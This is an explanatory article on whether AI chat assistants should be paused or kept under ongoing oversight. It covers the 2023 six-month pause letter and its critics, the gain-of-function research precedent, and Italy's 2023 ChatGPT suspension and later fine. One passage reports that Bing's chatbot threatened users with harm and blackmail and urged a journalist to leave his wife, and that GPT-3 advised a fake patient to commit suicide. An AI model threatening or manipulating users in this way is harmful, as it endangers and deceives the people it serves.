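# Pausing AI chat assistants or keeping them under ongoing oversight

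## What a pause stops and what oversight does instead

A chat assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million active users in two months, then the fastest growth of any consumer application, according to BCS, the British professional body for information technology. Within months, some people wanted to halt chat assistants, or the models behind them, until somebody had studied their effects on society, while others thought companies and regulators could control them as development and use continued. Some critics of a halt added that it might weaken the original concerns.

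### Where a halt can fall

Every chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that responds to a prompt by guessing the next word, as The Conversation explained in 2023. The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. To release the model, the developer usually runs it on its own computers and lets people reach it through a website or an app, or lets other companies build it into their products. After release, developers keep adjusting the model, add abilities such as web search, and occasionally replace it with a more capable one, often under the same product name.

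A halt can apply to any of these stages. A training pause stops work on more capable models but leaves existing products in use. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for one of at least six months in an open letter in March 2023. A service suspension stops the sale or use of an existing product, but its maker can still build the next one. Italy's privacy regulator imposed one on ChatGPT in spring 2023.

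A halt to release falls between a pause and ongoing oversight. Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, proposed one in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* in February 2023, a month before the open letter. Microsoft had just put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and within about a week users were reporting threats of harm and blackmail. In one two-hour conversation, the chatbot told a New York Times writer that it loved him and pushed him to leave his wife. It later emerged that similar incidents had occurred months before the public launch.

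Marcus and Rempel Garner described three options for governments. Governments could let the companies regulate themselves, or they could ban the research outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had urged. The third option was to allow controlled research but pause large-scale deployment, meaning the rapid release of open-ended chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, until a framework existed to ensure safety. They modeled this option on drug trials, which start with a few patients and grow only as the evidence satisfies a regulator. They also wanted severe penalties for misuse.

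The comparison with drugs is of limited help. A regulator can approve a medicine because the trial tests it against a named disease in a defined group of patients, but an open-ended chatbot has no single use of that kind, and Marcus and Rempel Garner did not say what evidence would have been enough. They also made the end of the pause depend on governments, most of which, by their account, were too slow and knew too little to keep up with AI. In the milder version on Rempel Garner's own site, they wrote of "considering a pause" on mass release, whereas the other version has governments pausing it.

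Pauses also differ in what starts and ends them. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed a debate on the question and described three kinds of pause. A simple pause runs for a fixed time. A "surgical" pause waits until dangerous AI is close, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. It lasts no longer than the leading developers' head start over less careful rivals. A regulatory pause lasts until a supervising agency is operating. Some of the debaters wanted a total stop, and some wanted no pause at all. OpenAI has promised something close to a surgical pause. Fortune (2026) reported its pledge to pause development at the level of risk it defines as "critical", until it can build better controls.

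### The tools of oversight

Ongoing oversight leaves development and use running while people test, report, audit and enforce. Its usual tools are these:

- Tests before release, in which the developer or an outsider tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, for instance by asking it to break into a computer. They cannot be enough alone. Testers may miss something, and, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out, later improvements, new uses and connections to other software can bring risks that were absent on the day of the test.
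- Incident reports, which collect harms and near misses after release. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to require a public reporting system. The same complaint asked for a halt to further commercial deployment of OpenAI's models.
- Audits by independent assessors. BCS recommended these in 2023, along with "sandboxes", trial settings in which a regulator watches a product and works with its maker. It conceded that no independently accredited AI auditors yet existed, and that the technical standards they would need were at least 12 to 18 months away.
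- Fines, which a regulator can levy without touching the product.
- Restriction or withdrawal after release. O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out a range of measures, from banning single users or capping their total number, through removing features or forbidding certain uses, to shutting the model down.

Oversight can include the power to pause, since shutting a model down suspends the service. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has suggested an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. It would test frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) and could halt a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Supporters of the 2023 letter also wanted standing powers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute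 said later that year that leaders needed the capability "to steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous".

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether evidence should be required to end a halt or to start one. A reserve power to halt a model is useful only if its holder will use it, and O'Brien and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that. Users come to depend on a newly released model, and customers and shareholders may then resist any restriction. Researchers also have a stake in keeping a model available, since, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes, they cannot easily reproduce its results once it is gone.

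### Collingridge's dilemma

This growth of dependence is half of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

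Parson (2016) explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology's effects show only after people have put it into products and rearranged their lives around it. By then, many of them have an interest in keeping it. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to reduce their emissions.

Chat assistants fit this pattern only partly. A company can switch off a model on its own computers very quickly, so change remains technically easy, but people soon come to depend on the assistants. Replika is a companion chatbot, an assistant designed to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. Its makers had changed its policies by February 2023, and Marcus and Rempel Garner noted that the change caused some users acute emotional distress.

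Those who favour a pause argue that if nobody can foresee the harm, it makes sense to stop early, while little would be lost by stopping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI far beyond human ability. Because nobody knows what level of capability would make a catastrophe possible, it recommends that governments set conservative limits now rather than wait until AI has passed that level.

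Those who favour oversight reply that people can learn what AI assistants do only by using them. Steven Mills, chief AI ethics officer at the consultancy BCG, asked in 2023 how anyone could regulate these tools without knowing what they can do. One of his examples was an employee pasting confidential meeting notes into an assistant to get a summary, a risk that comes more from office habits than from the model.

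Mills's argument is stronger against suspending a service than against pausing training. A suspension cuts off the experience from which people would learn. During a training pause, the public keeps using the existing assistants and researchers can keep studying them, though what they learn may not carry over to a more capable successor.

Collingridge's own advice leaned towards oversight. According to Genus and Stirling, he favoured taking small steps, keeping several options open and making decisions that are easy to correct, and he wanted scrutiny to continue even after a technology was entrenched. But he also thought that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, so anyone who expects the first serious failure of a very capable model to be irreversible can cite him in support of a pause.

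One precedent for pausing to study is the 1970s moratorium that held back early experiments in recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson attributed the success of such controls largely to public funding and a small, close-knit community of researchers, and he listed artificial intelligence among the technologies too loosely defined to control easily. Frontier AI development looks somewhat more like the DNA case than his account suggests, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. But those companies are privately funded, and their products were in mass use before the argument about pausing began.

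### The two claims

The first claim under test is that control does not require a halt. BCS made it in 2023: a pause would be unrealistic, would delay useful research in medicine and climate science, and would hand an advantage to whoever ignored it. Audits, health warnings, sandboxes and professional registration could manage the risks instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave the claim its current form when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In place of a halt he wants laws that cover five things:

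- risk assessment;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a company's systems similar to an employee's;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors;
- pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without stopping development.

The two arrive at the same conclusion from nearly opposite premises. BCS thought it misleading to expect "too powerful" AI even within six years. Three and a half years later, Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in domain after domain, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. More has come to depend on their shared conclusion as the models have improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful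 work can make the risks small, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

The second claim is that a pause lets concerns weaken over time. This can happen in three ways that people often confuse: attention fades, demands shrink, or the promised study never happens.

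Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in 2023 that the open letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". No pause had begun, so she was objecting to the debate over one, and more to its drawing attention elsewhere than to attention fading. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a contrary history. A public statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed within two months of the letter, and by May 2024 governments had agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. Governments were now acting on a worry that had been on the fringe. However, that history concerns loss of control over AI. Myers West was worried about market dominance, creative workers' jobs and exaggerated claims for products, and attention to loss of control may well have grown at the expense of those issues.

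A pause can be weakened before it starts or while it is in force, and it can also last longer than intended. Alexander described the 2023 letter as "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it", although many people signed. The organisers of the debate he reviewed could find no one to defend a simple six-month pause. One participant, Nora Belrose, predicted that once a pause was in force, developers would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, the question of when to lift the pause would turn into a culture war, and pressure to lift it would mount as other countries caught up. Another, Matthew Barnett, feared that a pause would become permanent, as other supposedly temporary moratoria had, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

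The argument about study is the most developed of the three. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the question for any pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought there was no good answer in 2023, because studying that year's models to prevent later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He considers today's models a rich source of insight, so he thinks extra time would now be useful. His argument is that useful study was impossible in 2023, which is a stronger claim than that nobody would have bothered. It leaves out harms that researchers could have studied in the assistants of the time, such as false answers or emotional dependence.

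The downside of an idle pause is easier to establish. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause in which nobody learns anything and computing power does not grow only adds to the time spent exposed to risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a short pause would itself bring more political will and more people to the open questions. That forecast can be checked against how people behaved during actual pauses.

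Oversight can also be diluted, or never begin. Parson observed that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment, both meant to inform decisions in advance, often decayed into procedural requirements. Collingridge warned of scrutiny that is too light or is done by people who cannot take an independent view. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. Lawmakers have also tried to pause oversight itself through a moratorium on the states' own AI laws, which the US Senate voted against 99–1 in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

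A fair comparison should use real cases of both pauses and oversight, and answer the same four questions about each. What exactly did a company or government stop or watch? What did anyone learn in the meantime? What expense or harm did it cause, and who bore it? Did somebody resolve the original concern, by changing the product or by showing that the worry was unfounded, or did people just stop raising it?

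## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month training pause

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The letter is dated 22 March and became public on 28 March. Institute staff drafted it after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

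### What would have stopped

The proposed pause would have affected only the few companies able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days after the letter, explained that products already on the market could stay in use and that most AI research could continue. ChatGPT's users would have noticed no change. OpenAI could have kept improving the product, since the institute wanted laboratories to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable.

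The letter called on AI companies to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and on outside auditors to check that everyone followed them. Systems that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called on developers to help governments set up new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they could not agree on one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

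The plan had several gaps. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied that most researchers accepted the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but it proposed no figure. It also didn't name a body to write the protocols or decide when they were good enough. The institute considered six months long enough for companies to start coordinating, but conceded that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause would end before regulators were ready to take over.

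The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Its list of prominent signatories included Bengio, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and three researchers at Google's DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some names were false because the text leaked before release and pranksters added people who had never signed. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the first day.

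Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was easy for critics to attack. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), a forum post about the letter, Will Aldred quoted a mid-April news report that Musk had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March and had secured thousands of processors for it. His conduct illustrates how hard it would have been to take anyone's promise to pause on trust, though it is little evidence of whether a pause was a good idea.

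### Why people signed

Few early signatories expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope that the laboratories would stop. Several thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A minority wanted the pause for its own sake, including the neuroethicist Peter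 Reiner, who thought it wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

Most of these signatories wanted to reach a particular audience. Reiner hoped to make it easier for companies to justify being cautious, and he believed they had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was aiming at governments because, he said, regulators would change things in a way that a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the public paid attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

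Their worries were also more ordinary than the letter's language about nonhuman minds. Interviewees talked about convincing falsehoods, better phishing emails, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Some were already troubled by people's attachment to chatbots. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, objected to products that present ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches and an assistant could hurt them without anyone intending it. By contrast, the programmer James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything beyond GPT-4.

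These results cannot be used to estimate percentages for all signatories. Only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, people at MIT were more likely to be emailed, and Struckman and Kupiec call the sample exceptionally small and biased. It also leaves out researchers who shared the worry but refused to sign. The interviews took place weeks after the letter was published, so some of the low expectations may be hindsight. The individual statements are more dependable, because the interviewees read and approved how the paper represented them.

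Even so, if many early signatories wanted attention and regulation, as the study suggests, they did not necessarily fail just because training continued. Support for the pause itself would also have been weaker than the list of 27,565 names suggests, and a company deciding whether to comply could probably tell.

### The case for carrying on

BCS objected on practical grounds that a pause would be "asymmetric", rewarding whoever ignored it. Companies, researchers, criminal groups and countries, possibly including the United Kingdom, might do so.

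The institute replied that very few organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. This addresses the concern about criminal groups, but it does not explain why the few leading companies would trust one another. The institute suspected that these companies would privately welcome a pause and kept going only because of competitive pressure, which a joint public commitment would relieve. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was improbable partly because the companies lacked this trust. Only a government moratorium, the letter's fallback, meets the objection, and the letter contained no plan for one.

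BCS was less persuasive on the harms of a pause. It described the institute's proposal as a pause in all AI research and development, and so counted delays to work on disease, hunger and climate change among those harms. The letter explicitly exempted AI development in general. BCS had a better argument available, based on a test it cited in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, advised a fake patient to commit suicide. BCS thought such answers would remain impossible to prevent without significant technical advances. If fixing some dangers of chat assistants requires better models, a ban on better models could prolong those dangers. How much depends on whether the fix requires a more capable model or only more careful work on an existing one. The letter allowed and encouraged that kind of work on existing models.

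BCS and the institute wanted much the same oversight, including independent audits and certification. BCS also cited research showing that regulatory sandboxes in the UK had brought products to market 40% faster than the normal process. The two disagreed about whether training should continue while this oversight was being set up. Standards for accredited audits were at least a year away, so under the BCS plan developers would train new models without accredited auditors in the meantime. That was tolerable if, as BCS believed, dangerously powerful AI was not coming soon, but anyone who disagreed had a reason to want the auditors first.

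### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong things. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI. In each case, they argued, the institute had picked a speculative version and passed over one that was already hurting people:

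- On misinformation, the institute feared a flood of deliberate propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that spreading propaganda was harder than writing it, and worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41.
- On work, the institute asked whether machines should take all the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
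- On safety, the institute feared losing control of civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that hackers would take over assistants with access to people's data and accounts, which required no advance in the models.

Their central point, which is hard to answer, is that pausing new development does nothing about harm from models already in use. They also doubted that a pause could contain the technology, because a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop, and new abilities and risks were coming mainly from connecting models to other software rather than from making them bigger. They preferred to regulate each application under product-safety and consumer-protection law, since a medical assistant and a search engine go wrong in different ways.

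Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models was the first source in the letter's footnotes. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that calling these programs "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust the output and shifts responsibility from the companies to the product. They wanted a legal duty to disclose training data and model designs, accountability for whatever a company's system produces, and a say for the people most affected, including artists and the workers who screen content.

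The institute replied that present harms also deserved work and that people could be concerned about both these and future ones. The MIT interviews partly support this, since many signatories shared the critics' concerns. Winfield, for instance, was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators. The letter also included liability and watermarking in its list of measures for governments. But the institute had asked companies to halt only the training of larger models, which would not have helped artists or moderators. Distraction is therefore a fair criticism of the letter's main demand, but less so of the people who signed it.

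Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed the pause because they thought AI was doing too much good to slow down. Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023) summarises their case. It argues that the fears were unrealistic, that a pause was unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that enforcement would do even more damage to competition and innovation. It also argues that six months would make little difference because human-level AI was decades away.

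In the online conversation behind that summary, LeCun argued that governments should regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, and leave research alone. He argued that nobody could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. He did accept one kind of halt, in which a product's maker should stop deploying it if a small trial revealed real harm.

Some signatories had an answer to LeCun's rule. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI "you only have one shot" in some possible futures. Waiting for a trial to reveal harm works only if people can survive the harm and notice it. Most of what chat assistants did in 2023 met both conditions. The disagreement is about their more capable successors. Ng and LeCun assumed that human-level AI was decades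 away, an assumption that looks much weaker after the progress Amodei described in 2026. LeCun's seat-belt argument has held up better, since Amodei also came to think that the models of 2023 were too primitive for anyone to learn from them how to make later ones safe.

### The gain-of-function precedent

The institute cited earlier pauses to show that one was possible. Its FAQs mention the halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Ng thought this a bad analogy because germs could plausibly escape from a laboratory, while he saw no realistic way for an AI to do so. A footnote to the letter also lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research makes a good test because the United States government paused it on stated terms, for a stated purpose, and more than a decade has passed since the pause began.

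Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen so that it can, for example, spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this to learn how pandemics might start. After a series of laboratory accidents, the U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October 2014 that it would release no new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air passages of mammals. Tests on natural strains could continue. The government only asked researchers who already had funding, from the government or elsewhere, to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

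Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the pause had affected 21 projects already under way and that 10 of them later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported at the time that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

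Defining what a pause covers was also difficult. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, is about experiments with hybrid coronaviruses that NIH officials placed outside the virus research pause. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful in mice with added human genes, and critics have disputed the officials' account ever since. Since experts could argue for years over a pause on three kinds of virus, the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" would not have been enough to settle which AI systems the letter covered.

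Unlike the Future of Life Institute, the government had assigned the study to specific bodies. A federal biosecurity board was to draft recommendations, and the National Research Council was to hold a conference on them. Officials allowed six months for advice and three for writing a policy, but the process took three years and two months, ending on 19 December 2017. That day, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the health department issued a framework for reviewing proposals for research that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen. Experts quoted in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, welcomed the framework but said it left questions open, such as how to publish risky findings responsibly.

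The promised study did happen and produced a standing system of oversight, which is evidence against the idea that people always waste a pause. But it did not resolve the concern. In 2017, WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* suggested that the change might end a long saga. After the Covid-19 pandemic revived the fear of laboratory leaks, a presidential order in 2025 suspended such research again, and this time NIH accepted no requests for exceptions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that in July 2026 the government ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function work altogether. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the new policy would impede the response to future outbreaks.

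Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, called the 2014 pause "really excellent news". He is less sure about the new policy, which he thinks could prove too lax or too strict. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports his view in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) and adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

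The precedent therefore supports the institute's case less than it hoped. The government could pause this research because it was paying for it, whereas no single funder could have withheld money from OpenAI or Google. The government also had a narrow definition and a named board, yet the work took more than three times as long as planned. An AI pause that began with none of these advantages was unlikely to complete its work in six months.

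### When the six months ended

The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what happened instead. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House had called emergency meetings, and the British government was preparing a summit on AI safety. Russell said that governments had "returned to the office" after ignoring warnings since Alan Turing's in 1951. But Gary Marcus, who had also signed the letter, said that "no new laws have passed," that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data, and that nobody had found a way to keep language models from making things up.

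The institute's own demands had changed by then. It now wanted governments to register large concentrations of computing power, require audits, and license the release of powerful systems only after their developers had proved them safe. These demands were weaker than an immediate halt in one respect, since training could continue and governments would decide only later whether to permit release. But they were more specific, and they placed the burden of proof on developers permanently rather than for six months.

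The letter almost certainly increased attention to the risk of losing control of AI, though nobody can separate its effect from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The best evidence comes from Ng, a critic of the letter, who complained that the proposal had received far more attention than it deserved and that the pessimists had framed the debate much better than the optimists. Some sympathisers had worried that such an early alarm would look like crying wolf. Chris Leong, commenting under Stein-Perlman's post, supported the letter partly because he thought it was hard to get people to do the same thing twice. But the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a stronger demand, drew more signatures. The institute lists 134,015, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter.

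It is harder to judge whether this took attention away from present harms. The institute's list of achievements is mostly about catastrophic risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, and the problem of false answers, which was on Marcus's list, was no closer to being solved. But regulators used their existing powers while the argument continued. Three days after the letter became public, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and by 4 April Canada's privacy commissioner was investigating a complaint that the company had used personal information without consent.

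## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

A software fault led to Italy's order. On 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards used to pay for ChatGPT Plus, the subscription version. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of the fault from the press, opened an investigation on its own initiative, and issued its order on 30 March.

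### Four grounds for an emergency order

The leak set off the investigation, but the Garante based the order on older and broader problems. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list its four findings:

- OpenAI had not told people how it collected and used their personal data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models.
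- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts.
- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over, but the company did nothing to check ages, so younger children could receive answers unsuited to them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets a national authority restrict or forbid a company's use of personal data. The Garante's president used this power under an emergency procedure to issue an order that would last until the investigation was complete. The order covered the data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done in response.

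Formally, the Garante had halted data processing, not the website. But an assistant cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy and promised to cooperate. People elsewhere kept using ChatGPT.

### Nine conditions for coming back

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release issued the next day, said that compliance would remove the urgency behind the order but that the investigation would continue. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline.

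The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI, records both the conditions and the company's replies. With related conditions merged, they compare as follows:

| What the Garante demanded | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training, and show the explanation before sign-up | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training and linked to it from the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
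| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | 30 April | Created a form for objections and deletion requests, and an opt-out for users' own data |
| Correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or delete the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or form, but was still researching how to make corrections |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
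| Turn away everyone who gives an age under 18 | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| Plan a real age check, then introduce it | 31 May for the plan, 30 September for the check | Listed options in May and chose a supplier in September |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

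The changes to information and objections also applied outside Italy. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that the new objection form was open to users across the European Union.

The change of legal basis had limited effect. Consent, the other option the Garante allowed, would have required OpenAI to ask people first. Under legitimate interest, a company may use personal data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who can then object. OpenAI therefore continued to train on personal data by default unless people objected. None of the nine conditions required the company to withdraw or retrain its existing models.

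The Garante reduced its demand about children before ChatGPT returned. It had asked OpenAI to keep out all minors, at least those who gave their real age, but it let the service resume with an age check that a 14-year-old could pass by claiming to have a parent's permission. A stronger check was due in September. OpenAI then named Yoti, an age-checking company, which would examine identity documents or estimate age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. The selfie estimates are accurate enough to tell a small child from an adult, but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

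OpenAI had no technical way to correct false statements about people. The Garante had foreseen this and allowed deletion instead, but both correction and deletion depend on the person finding out that ChatGPT has said something false about them.

The information campaign caused the most open dispute. OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave an interview. The Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it. When OpenAI proposed adding television and radio messages, the Garante replied that the plans fell below expectations and were unlikely to reach enough people. It also refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

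### The investigation and the fine

The Garante received most of its information about ChatGPT's training after the suspension had ended. It sent OpenAI questions on 4 April 2023, and OpenAI sent its main reply on 19 May, three weeks after the service resumed. OpenAI said it had trained its models on public internet pages, data licensed from others, and contributions from users and the trainers it employed. It said it had left out websites with large volumes of personal data.

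OpenAI also sent its data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people's privacy. The first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The date fits the Garante's later finding that OpenAI had not shown it had chosen a legal basis before it started using people's data. It also suggests that OpenAI had begun some privacy work before Italy intervened.

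The Garante asked further questions in October 2023, brought formal charges in January 2024 and held a hearing that April. It adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. OpenAI was to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that the company had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak;
- failed to show a legal basis for training;
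- given people inadequate information;
- launched without a system for checking ages;
- failed to run the campaign demanded in 2023.

This list does not include false statements about people, which were one of the four grounds for the original order. The Garante had sent the Irish Data Protection Commission its files on violations it considered ongoing.

OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and announced an appeal. According to SecurityWeek, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy in the relevant period, which would put that revenue at around €800,000. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also questions the amount, though it considers the violations themselves hard to dispute. It points out that the Garante had fined Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance, only €5 million more.

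In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

### Why Italy lost the case

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the European Union deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is, in cases that affect people in several countries. A company without such an office deals with each national authority separately. OpenAI had no main office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so Italy could act alone in March 2023.

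OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order. The Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. This was about three weeks after the Garante brought charges and almost nine months before it fined the company.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company sets up a European base during a case. The court therefore relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The court held that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully but should have handed them to Ireland in February 2024.

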